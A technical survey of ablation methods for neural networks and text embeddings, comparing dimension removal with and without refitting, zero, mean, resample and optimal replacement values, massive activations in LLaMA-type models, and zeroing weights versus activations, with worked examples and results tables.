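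Suppose two coordinates always have the same value and a classifier gives each a weight of 1. Deleting one halves their joint contribution if the classifier stays fixed, but a refitted classifier can give the remaining coordinate a weight of 2 and lose nothing. Deletion without refitting therefore measures how much the existing classifier relies on a coordinate, while deletion with refitting measures what the coordinate offers that the others can't replace.

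Statisticians know the second kind of test as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, where a covariate is an input variable. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) defines it by fitting a predictor $\hat\mu$ with all the variables and another, $\hat\mu_{(-j)}$, without variable $j$, and comparing their errors on a new case:

$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{(-j)}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|.$$

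Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), presenting *xplainfi*, a software package for such scores, distinguish a variable's importance to one fixed model from its importance to a learning procedure. Measuring the second usually requires refitting. If the embedding's coordinates are the variables, the classification test is LOCO applied to logistic regression. Remove-and-retrain tests extend the idea to a whole ranking by deleting the top-scoring dimensions, training again and checking how far performance falls. Li and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they retrained without GloVe dimensions 31 and 26.

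The meaning of a degrading dimension depends on the readout. Cosine similarity can't reduce the weight of a bad coordinate, so the coordinate may itself harm retrieval, whereas a trained classifier can give it a weight of zero. With unlimited training data and perfect fitting, an extra coordinate could therefore never make the best linear classifier worse. If removing one raises the classification score, the likely causes are overfitting to a small training set, incomplete training (MTEB stops after at most 100 iterations) or chance in the test texts. The 430 dimensions of E5-large that degrade classification are thus better evidence about the classifier than about flaws in the embedding.

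*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that, for optimal models, a nonzero LOCO score implies that the variable carries information about the target beyond what the other variables provide. This guarantee does not extend to a logistic regression trained on limited data.

### How strong the evidence is

Removing a single dimension has a tiny effect. E5-large scores about 0.714 on classification, and removing any one dimension changes that by around 0.0003 or less. The score is an average over 12 datasets, so a change of 0.36 percentage points on one dataset alone could produce the largest effects. *MMTEB* (2025), a later extension of the benchmark, describes training the classifier ten times for robustness, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

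Takeshita and colleagues report no significance test for the single removals. The counts alone can't replace one, because every comparison for an encoder uses the same intact score. If the intact vectors narrowly misrank results for several of these queries by chance, many different removals will correct those errors and count as improvements. This could explain part of MPNet's drop from 77% degrading dimensions on retrieval to 32% on classification.

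A LOCO test would use fresh data and a stricter threshold. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference* recommends dividing the significance level by the number of variables under test. For E5-large, a 5% level would become about 0.005% per dimension, so an effect would have to be nearly four standard errors above zero. The paper also shows why fresh data matter, in a simulation with 200 observations of 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. A selection method picked 17 variables from the first half of the data, including all five of these. On the second half, the intervals for those five were well above zero, while the intervals for the other 12 were around zero.

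Takeshita and colleagues then removed only the degrading dimensions, in growing numbers. Retrieval improved at first for most encoders, and Sentence-T5 rose above its original score. When they removed only the helpful dimensions, performance fell quickly. But they had picked the dimensions by their effect on the same retrieval datasets, which tends to produce a gain from removing the degrading ones even if many of the choices reflect chance. Picking dimensions on half the queries and testing them on the other half would have avoided this problem.

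They also looked for dimensions that degrade performance on several datasets. None did so on all 13, but more than 20% of MPNet's dimensions did so on five. Chance could produce this result. If each dimension had an independent 40% chance of degrading performance on each dataset, about 22% would do so on exactly five and practically none on all 13.

The best evidence for truly harmful dimensions comes from E5-Mistral's outliers. The researchers chose these 32 dimensions for their extreme values, without looking at retrieval scores, so selection can't explain the rise from 0.626 to 0.651. The gap is about 40 times the standard deviation among the ten control sets. Twelve of the 32 were also among the 19 dimensions that appeared unusually harmful when dimensions were removed one at a time.

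Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study combinations of dimensions, because doing so would have required too much computation. Each count describes removals with every other dimension in place, so the dimensions counted as degrading aren't necessarily safe to delete together. For example, removing any one of 498 dimensions raised Contriever's retrieval score, but removing them in bulk brought no improvement over the full vector. The score still declined, though more slowly than when dimensions were cut from the end of the vector.

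### Halving a language model's last hidden state

The same paper tries a bulk cut on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It removes half of the last hidden state, just before the matrix that converts it into logits, along with the matching part of that matrix. The readout is fixed, since nobody retrained the matrix. The effect depended heavily on the task:

| Model | Test | Full state | First half removed | Last half removed |
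|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | MMLU | 0.681 | 0.580 | 0.586 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 0.764 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Qwen | MMLU | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| Qwen | GSM8K | 0.766 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems that the model solves in writing. Llama kept 85% of its MMLU score, but random guessing would score 25%, so it kept only about 77% of its advantage over guessing. On GSM8K it lost almost all of its score. One likely reason is that errors accumulate. If the halved state led to an acceptable token 97% of the time, a 150-token solution would have about a 1% chance of containing no mistakes.

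According to the paper, both models kept more than 80% of their performance on three of six tasks. The results for two of these, SQuAD v2 and HellaSwag, are doubtful, which leaves only MMLU. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, all four halved versions scored exactly 50.07%. A model that never answered would get the same score, because that is the share of questions that have no answer. The figures for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sentence endings, are identical to those for MMLU in both models, which suggests a copying error.

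### Later work on redundancy and Matryoshka training

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that the number of dimensions that can be removed with little loss depends on the task. They studied encoders that take an instruction along with the text, and kept only the first dimensions of each embedding. On classification, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34 with the first two of its 3,584 dimensions, higher than E5-large with all 1,024 (75.69). Retrieval was more sensitive to truncation, although gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points with 512 dimensions.

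Tsukagoshi and Sasano also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. For gte-Qwen2 it was 22 with classification prompts, 11 with clustering prompts and 32 for search queries. The vectors for classification and clustering were also less evenly spread. Tsukagoshi and Sasano conclude that these vectors are more redundant, which seems to conflict with Takeshita and colleagues' finding that spread and correlation explain little. Differences in how the tasks use the vectors could reconcile the two findings. Classification fits a new classifier to the shortened vectors and clustering fits new clusters, whereas retrieval and sentence similarity, the two tasks sensitive to shortening, compare the vectors directly. Most of the classification tasks also have only two possible answers, which may not take many dimensions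 to separate.

Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, found the same contrast when they also stored each coordinate with fewer bits. With 0.1% of the original storage, gte-Qwen2 kept at best 52% of its retrieval score, but 0.01% was enough to keep 99.5% of its classification score.

Matryoshka training prepares an encoder to have its vectors shortened. It adds up the loss for several lengths of the same vector, such as its first 64, 128 and 256 coordinates, so that each shortened version works alone. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they had Matryoshka training. The ordinary encoders were usually better until about 80% of the dimensions were removed, and Matryoshka training helped only beyond that. They always removed the last dimensions, although the paper calls this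 "random truncation".

Matryoshka training changes where the information lies. In the trained encoders, the early coordinates varied much more than the later ones. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found that in three other Matryoshka models, the first coordinates grouped texts by topic better than the same number of shuffled coordinates or the last ones. In such models, removing a single dimension would probably have the largest effect near the start of the vector.

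A single score per dimension also averages over queries for which different dimensions matter. D'Erasmo, Campagnano and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of DIME*, choose dimensions separately for each query. They model a query's coordinate as a true signal $\theta_i$ plus noise with variance $\varepsilon^2$. Keeping the coordinate adds $\varepsilon^2$ to the expected squared error and setting it to zero adds $\theta_i^2$, so removal reduces the error whenever $\theta_i^2 < \varepsilon^2$, even if the coordinate carries some real information.

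On one set of search queries, their method kept an average of 54% of the dimensions of TAS-B, another encoder, and raised its retrieval score from 0.719 to 0.766. But it chose those dimensions using a relevant document that a language model had written for each query, so part of the gain may come from the added information in that document.

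## What value replaces the removed activation

Deleting a coordinate from a stored embedding leaves a shorter vector that a search engine can still use. Inside a network, the next layer has a weight for every coordinate and needs a number to multiply it by, so an experimenter who removes an activation must write something in its place. The usual choices for the activation $h_i(x)$ of unit $i$ on input $x$ are:

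| Replacement | Value written | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The difference from a network in which the unit is always off |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[h_i(x')]$ | Dependence on how far this activation is from its average |
| Resample | $h_i(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random | Dependence on having this input's value and not another input's |
| Counterfactual | $h_i(\pi(x))$ | Dependence on the fact that differs between $x$ and $\pi(x)$ |
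| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x;\,h_i \leftarrow a),\,M(x))\big]$ | The loss that remains when the unit holds the best possible constant |

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset, and $\pi(x)$ is a copy of the input with one relevant fact changed, such as the names in the sentence about John and Mary. $M(x)$ is the intact output, and $L$ measures how far the ablated output is from it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats zero, mean and resample replacement as uncontrolled points on one continuous scale.

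### The constant part of an activation

In the three-unit network, the input $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ gives activations of 2, 3 and 2. Their averages over the dataset are 1, 2 and 2. The last step is a weighted sum, so writing $r_i$ over $h_i$ has the effect $a_i(h_i - r_i)$, with weights of 2, −1 and 1. Each row below lists three separate removals, one per unit:

| Replacement | Values written for $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ | Effects |
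|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 4, −3, 2 |
| Mean | 1, 2, 2 | 2, −1, 0 |
| Resample, from $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 2$ | 0, 2, 3 | 4, −1, −1 |
| Counterfactual, from $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ | 0, 1, 2 | 4, −2, 0 |

The effects of zero and mean replacement differ by the weight times the average activation, which is 2, −2 and 2 for the three units. This constant part is what the unit adds to the output when its activation is average. Zeroing removes both the constant part and the part specific to this input, while mean replacement removes only the input-specific part. Replacing $h_3$ with its mean has no effect because its activation on this input already equals its mean.

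The counterfactual input differs from the original only in $x_1$. Unit $h_3$ doesn't depend on $x_1$, so its effect is zero. The three effects sum to 2, which is how far the output falls when $x_1$ drops from 2 to 0.

Mean replacement causes trouble for a plain average over the dataset. If the output is linear in a unit, the departures above and below the mean cancel, so the average effect is zero for every unit, useful or not. A loss or a distance avoids this. With the squared difference between intact and ablated outputs, the average for a constant $r$ is

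$$a_i^2\left[\mathrm{Var}(h_i) + (\bar h_i - r)^2\right],$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the mean activation and $\mathrm{Var}(h_i)$ its variance. The mean makes this as small as possible, so in this simple case mean and optimal replacement coincide. Resampling gives $2a_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_i)$, because the new value varies as much as the old one. If $x_2$ is 0, 1 and 2 equally often, the average for $h_3$ is 0.67 with the mean, 1.33 with resampling and 4.67 with zero. Most of the zero figure comes from the constant part.

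Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample replacement delete only information that varies across the dataset, so the choice of dataset determines what they remove. Consider a neuron that signals "a name comes next". If every sentence in the dataset calls for a name, the neuron's activation would be nearly constant, so replacing it with the mean would leave the signal in place and the neuron would score close to zero. That is helpful for studying how the model selects one name over another, but it would be misleading for studying how the model comes to produce a name at all.

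Miller and colleagues prefer these two replacements to zero, which they regard as an arbitrary reference point that can push a model far from its usual activations. They also compared seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two used the same ablation procedure.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. Deletion removes the information about the input that the activation carried. Spoofing inserts false information. The new value may lead later layers to treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations in a combination that never occurred in training.

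Such conflicts are hard to avoid. In the three-unit network, $h_2$ always equals $h_1 + h_3 - 1$ when the inputs aren't negative. Zeroing $h_2$ changes the activations from (2, 3, 2) to (2, 0, 2), which no nonnegative input can produce. Replacing $h_2$ with its mean gives (2, 2, 2), which is also impossible. The conflict does no harm here because the last step is a weighted sum, but a later nonlinear layer could respond to it in ways that training never corrected.

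To measure the effect of deletion alone, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without the component if everything else stayed fixed. They call a replacement total if the new value is independent of the input, as it is with zero, the mean or a random resample. Counterfactual replacement, which uses the activation from an altered sentence, is only partial because that sentence shares most of its words with the original, so the new activation can still carry information about it. Adding random noise to an activation is also partial, because the original value is still in the sum.

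They prove that no total replacement has a smaller average loss than the optimal constant. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the constant $a$ replaces the activation on every input. Take any total method and call its value $A$, which may be random. Because $A$ is independent of the input, the average loss on the occasions when $A$ equals $a$ is simply $g(a)$. The method's overall loss gap is the average of these values, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value $g$ can take:

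$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \;\geq\; \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

The proof requires the replacement value to be independent of the input, since a method that could choose a different value for each input might beat every constant. All total methods delete all the information the activation carried about the input, so Li and Janson conclude that any excess over $\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$ comes from spoofing. They concede that the optimal constant may still cause a little spoofing, because every possible value might convey something.

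No formula gives the best constant for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. If the descent doesn't reach the best value, the true optimal gap is smaller than the gap at the constant they find.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small by removing one attention head or one whole MLP layer at a time, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. The second column of the table gives the optimal gap as a share of each method's gap, for the median component. The third shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the counterfactual ranking, where 1 means the same order.

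| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, the gap from zeroing was nine times the optimal gap, and by Li and Janson's argument about 89% of it was spoofing. Using the mean gave a smaller gap, but still three times the optimal one. The rank correlations are evidence for the optimal constant only if the counterfactual ranking is a good standard. Li and Janson think the counterfactual method may be the best of the earlier ones if researchers can construct suitable pairs of sentences, which is difficult for many tasks.

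These figures describe whole heads and layers, which output vectors. Replacing one neuron among thousands disturbs later layers much less, and the share of spoofing could be quite different. Li and Janson's loss also compares the ablated output with the intact output, not with the right answer, so a neuron has a positive gap whether it improves the model's answers or makes them worse, as with KL divergence.

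### When the mean does more damage than zero

Morcos and colleagues found that clamping a unit to its mean hurt their image networks more than clamping it to zero, and they used zero for all their ablations. This is compatible with Li and Janson's result, though it looks like the reverse, because their proof concerns only the best constant. It does not rank zero against the mean, and the best constant can be close to either.

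The networks that Morcos and colleagues studied use ReLU, so a unit can be exactly zero on most inputs. For example, a unit might have an activation of 10 on the 10% of images that show a cat and 0 on all others, and add its activation to the score for "cat". Its mean activation is 1. If the correct label scores 0.5 higher than "cat" on every non-cat image, replacing the activation with its mean makes the network misclassify all of those images, which are 90% of the dataset. Replacing it with 0 can only cause errors on the cat images, because the activation is already 0 on the rest.

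In this example, the average squared error would still be slightly lower with the mean (9) than with zero (10), because the large errors on cats make up most of it. Which replacement is less disruptive can therefore depend on the output measure as well as on the unit.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, suppose more generally that a neuron has a default value, usually zero, and departs from it when the input contains something the neuron responds to. Replacing the activation with a value far from the default adds noise as well as removing information. They therefore propose "peak ablation", which replaces the activation with the neuron's most common value, which is zero for the cat unit.

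One study compared replacement values for neurons inside attention layers, removing a random half at once. In Mistral 7B, a language model, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the peak value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Resampling left only 18–27%, but the new values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which is harsher than drawing from the dataset. In an image model, the peak, the mean and zero were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, the peak was best with half the neurons removed and the worst of the three with 90% removed.

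The small differences aren't surprising, since most of these neurons have activations spread symmetrically around zero, which puts all three values close together. Attention neurons also have no ReLU, so the experiment doesn't directly test the explanation of Morcos and colleagues' result.

### Massive activations

A few activations in language models have a default value far from zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of up to about 2,600 in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. They occurred only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-70B, some exceeded 15,000.

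These values vary little from one text to another. Across 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. An activation of median size varied much more relative to its mean, averaging 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

The researchers replaced the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, at most four numbers in LLaMA2-7B, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better predictions, and the average accuracy on five tasks:

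| Model | Values written | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None (intact) | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None (intact) | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, like the constant 1 in the formula for $h_3$. Replacing them with their mean would make them look irrelevant, while replacing them with zero would make them look like some of the most important numbers in the model. Both results are correct, because the values carry almost no information about the text but the later layers can't work without them.

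The mean has to be computed over the same token positions it replaces. If the first of 4,096 tokens has a value of 2,557, that value adds only about 0.6 to the dimension's average over all tokens, so replacing it with that average would be almost the same as zeroing it. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, avoided the problem by computing separate means for the first token and for later ones.

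Owen and colleagues repeated the test on a wide range of models. Replacing the activations with their mean left perplexity almost unchanged in all of them, but the damage from zeroing varied enormously. Zeroing raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B and from 10.9 to 110 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. They found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would badly damage.

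Zeroing a value in one layer may also understate its importance if later layers can restore it. In GPT-2, Owen and colleagues saw hardly any change in perplexity. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) applied a stronger intervention to GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B, holding three massive dimensions at zero or at their median in every layer. The loss rose from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, while doing the same to three random dimensions raised it by at most 0.18. The test used only eight sequences, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Holding whole dimensions fixed also removes their ordinary values at other tokens, so the massive values may not account for all of the increase.

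### How normalization spreads the effect

Much of the damage probably comes from normalization, because removing a large value shrinks the divisor. For example, RMSNorm without its learned scale divides (3, 4) by about 3.54, which gives about (0.85, 1.13). Zeroing the first entry lowers the divisor to about 2.83 and gives about (0, 1.41), so the second entry comes out 25% larger.

Zeroing one coordinate multiplies all the others by $1/\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the coordinate's share of the squared length. If the 3 in (3, 4) is zeroed, $s$ is 9/25 and the factor is 1.25. For a typical coordinate among 4,096, the factor is only about 1.0001.

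In the first token of LLaMA2-7B, however, zeroing one coordinate can greatly change the others. If its two massive values are 2,557 and −1,507 and the other 4,094 coordinates have a root mean square of 0.5, zeroing the larger value nearly doubles every other coordinate after normalization. Zeroing both multiplies the rest by about 93. Replacing the larger value with its mean, when the true value is one standard deviation lower, changes the others by only about 4%.

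*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how later layers use the normalized vector. While the massive values are present, they account for almost all of the vector's length, so normalization shrinks the other values nearly to zero. Quite different tokens therefore end up with almost the same vector. Many attention heads attend mostly to the tokens with this near-constant vector, a pattern known as an attention sink.

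Removing the massive values can destroy the attention sink. In Llama-3-8B, the clamping in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* cut the share of attention on the first token from 67.5% to 4.9%. But in GPT-2 and Pythia, the loss rose sharply even though the sinks survived the same clamping, so destroying the sink can't explain all of the damage.

A model can predict text well without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The standard design reached a maximum activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a second normalization at the end of each block cut the maximum to 520, and perplexity was slightly better at 9.8. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a maximum of 17,536 in one standard model and 378 in a version with gated attention, which adds a learned multiplier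 to the attention layers. As with GloVe dimension 31, the trained network relies on massive activations even though the task doesn't require them.

### When the choice changes the conclusion

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, shows that the same components can pass or fail a test depending on the replacement value. For each prediction of a model built like GPT-2 small, Oskin identified a set of neurons and attention channels that seemed responsible. In one test, Oskin replaced only this set and counted how often the prediction changed. In the other, Oskin kept the set, replaced everything else, and counted how often the prediction survived:

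| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the set: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the set: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The choice made little difference to the first test but a large difference to the second. Oskin attributes this to most of what the model writes into the residual stream lowering the predicted token's logit. Zeroing everything outside the set removes those contributions too, which can raise the logit above its value in the intact model. The same thing happens in the three-unit network. With $h_1$ and $h_3$ kept, the output is 6 if $h_2$ is set to zero and 4 if it is set to its mean, compared with 3 in the intact network.

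The replacement value can also change how components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used single removals to look for backup heads in GPT-2 small, which are attention heads that compensate when others are missing. It scored each ranking by the chance that a true backup head ranks above a head that isn't one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ranking scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random values matched to each dimension's mean and spread, and 0.753 with the mean. No replacement made single removals good at finding backup heads, whereas the paper's own method, which takes other removals into account, scored at least 0.941 with all four.

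Large differences between groups of components have depended less on the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that zeroing the neurons most important for one task harmed that task far more than zeroing another task's neurons did, and using the mean instead of zero led to the same conclusions. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced GSM8K performance by 40.6% with zero and 36.3% with the mean. The standard deviations were about 6, so the two results are compatible.

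Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest check in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which covers 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with values from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as language or formal reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Replacing the activations with zero or the mean gave similar results.

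A tenfold difference is large enough to remain clear even if the replacement value distorts both sides of the comparison. Oskin's second test has no such margin, because it replaces nearly every component at once and their constant parts add up. Scores for single dimensions often differ by much less than tenfold, so replacement values that agree on groups may still rank individual neurons differently. Scoring each dimension with both zero and the mean doubles the number of ablated runs, but it also shows which dimensions matter mainly for their constant part.

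## Zeroing weights instead of activations

All of these replacements overwrite an activation while the network runs. An experimenter can also edit the weights around a unit before the run. Some of these edits reproduce a zero ablation exactly, while others remove only part of the unit's contribution.

A hidden unit computes

$$h_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i\Big)$$

and adds $a_{ki}h_i$ to the input of each unit $k$ in the next layer. The $w_{ij}$ are its incoming weights, $b_i$ is its bias, and the $a_{ki}$ are its outgoing weights.

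### Which weights to zero

Setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero makes every product $a_{ki}h_i$ zero, whatever the value of $h_i$. This has the same effect on the next layer as zeroing the activation, on every input and with any activation function.

Zeroing a unit's incoming weights and bias fixes its output at $\sigma(0)$ on every input, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. This value is 0 for ReLU and for GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU used in many language models, so the edit has the same effect as zeroing the activation. A unit with the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, would output 0.5 instead.

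Zeroing the incoming weights but not the bias holds the unit at $\sigma(b_i)$. Zeroing a single weight cuts one connection. In the three-unit network, with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and an intact output of 3, the edits have these effects:

| Weights set to zero | Value of the unit | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $h_3$ to $y$ | 2, but unused | 1 | 2 |
| From $x_2$ to $h_3$, and the bias of $h_3$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
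| From $x_2$ to $h_3$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| From $x_1$ to $h_2$ | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| From $x_2$ to $h_2$ | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Both weights into $h_2$ | 0 | 6 | −3 |

The first two rows match the effect of ablating $h_3$. Cutting only its incoming weight has half that effect, because the bias of 1 keeps the unit on. With a negative bias, ReLU would have returned 0 and the effect would have been the same as ablation. Cutting one outgoing weight is enough here only because $h_3$ has no others, while a neuron in a language model typically has thousands.

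The effects of the two cuts into $h_2$ add up to the effect of ablating the unit, −2 − 1 = −3, but only because the sum inside ReLU stays positive throughout. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -1$, the activation of $h_2$ is 1, and ablating it has an effect of −1. Cutting $x_1$ also turns the unit off, with an effect of −1, while cutting $x_2$ raises the activation to 2, with an effect of 1. The effects of the two cuts now add up to 0 rather than −1. Scores for single connections therefore don't generally add up to the score for the unit.

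Llama and many other recent models compute each MLP neuron as $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot p$, where $g$ and $p$ are weighted sums with separate weights. Without biases, zeroing either set of weights makes the neuron's output zero.

The equivalence for outgoing weights fails if a normalization layer lies between the unit and those weights. In the version of the small network that divides its hidden values by their root mean square, zeroing the activation $h_1$ has an effect of 1.74, while zeroing its outgoing weight has an effect of 1.68, because $h_1$ still counts toward the divisor. Zeroing the outgoing weight of each of the three units in turn has effects of 1.68, −1.26 and 0.84, which add up to the output of 1.26. The effects of zeroing the activations add up to only 0.11.

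### Inputs, positions and layers

A weight edit applies to every text and every token position. It can set an activation to a constant. For example, an experimenter can hold $h_2$ at its mean of 2 by zeroing both incoming weights and setting the unit's bias to 2. But a weight edit can't turn off a neuron only at the last token, or insert the activation from another input, as resampling and counterfactual replacement require.

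Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that zeroing a component and patching in its value from another input measure different quantities. When the output is linear in the component, zeroing removes the component's contribution on the current input, while patching changes the output by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs. Suppose that two units each add −0.5 to the total on one input and 1 on a second input, and that a negative total means "no" and a positive one means "yes". Patching either unit from the second input into the first changes the total from −1 to 0.5 and the answer to "yes", while zeroing either unit changes the total to −0.5 and leaves the answer at "no".

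Khemais saw the same pattern in a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task. Patching the output of one MLP layer changed the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs, but ablating the weights that feed that output left 57% of the answers correct.

Khemais also proves that, for a single component, projecting a direction out of its activation is equivalent to projecting it out of its output weights. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 and $W$ the output matrix, the edit replaces $W$ with

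$$W(I - uu^{\top}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $u$ lies along a single coordinate, this sets that coordinate's outgoing weights to zero. In five trained networks, the two routes differed by at most 0.0000077 logits, compared with typical outputs of 3.9 to 8.5. Estimating the direction from different data for one of the routes raised the difference to as much as 6.6 logits. A large disagreement between the routes is thus more likely to mean that they removed different directions.

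When several components are removed, the order of computation matters. Khemais predicted the effect of removing an attention head and the MLP layer after it while holding what remained of the MLP's output at its original value, but the edited network recomputes the MLP from the changed residual stream. Across 39 combinations of components, the prediction matched the network's answer less often when the held and recomputed values differed more (rank correlation −0.83). An activation ablation that recomputes every later step would agree with the weight edit, so the mismatch comes from freezing values, not from the choice between weights and activations.

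A coordinate of the residual stream is harder to remove by zeroing weights than a neuron, because many layers write to it. Zeroing one layer's weights into the coordinate removes only what that layer adds. To keep the coordinate at zero throughout, an experimenter has to edit the embeddings and every layer that writes to it. Ablating the activation at layer 10 instead deletes what earlier layers wrote but lets later layers write to the coordinate again.

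Instead of zeroing the activation, one can zero the weights applied to that coordinate in every layer that reads it. The value then stays in the residual stream and still counts toward the divisor in normalization layers. Massive activations seem to affect later layers largely through that divisor, so for them, zeroing the weights and zeroing the activation could give very different results.

### Two normalization parameters in BERT

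In BERT-type models, zeroing weights can ablate a single hidden dimension. Each block ends by adding its result to the running vector and applying LayerNorm to the sum, and the output becomes the new running vector. Setting LayerNorm's learned scale and shift to zero for one coordinate therefore makes that coordinate zero for every token. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) did this in every layer at once, which ablates the dimension after every layer and takes 24 parameters in a 12-layer model. Timkey and van Schijndel used the same two parameters for their activation ablations.

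Kovaleva and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions, whose scale and shift were both unusually far from average in many layers. They measured the cross-entropy loss on masked words from Wikipedia:

| Model | Intact | One ordinary dimension | Most damaging outlier | All outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 7.85 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.95 | 3.21 | 6.92 |
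| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 |

In the paper's table, zeroing 24 parameters raises RoBERTa's loss by a factor of 2.6, and zeroing all 48 parameters in the model's two outliers raises it by a factor of 3.9. The paper's text, however, gives the increase for 24 parameters as almost a factor of four.

In preliminary tests, the researchers also zeroed matching positions in the linear layers and the input embeddings. They report "no significant change" but give no figures. This is plausible because zeroing a linear layer's output at one position leaves the value already in the running vector there intact, and LayerNorm then applies its own scale and shift, which no edit to a linear layer removes. In BERT-base, the shift for outlier dimension 308 in the first layer is −1.325, while the average shift is −0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.099.

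The linear layers they name also include those for queries, keys and values, whose output coordinates are internal to the attention heads, so position 308 in a query vector has no special connection with position 308 in the running vector. The contrast therefore shows how much more one edit removes than the other, and is not evidence that LayerNorm computes something especially important.

Zeroing the two parameters in only the first layer or only the last did little damage. The damage grew as the researchers zeroed them in more layers, probably in part because the layers left unchanged restore a value at that position.

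GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before each attention and MLP layer, so the shortcut doesn't work there. Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the MLP layers' output weights and biases for one dimension, and the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. They suggest that GPT-2 was more robust because it was larger. Another possible reason is that the embeddings and attention layers could still write to the dimension. Zeroing six dimensions together multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

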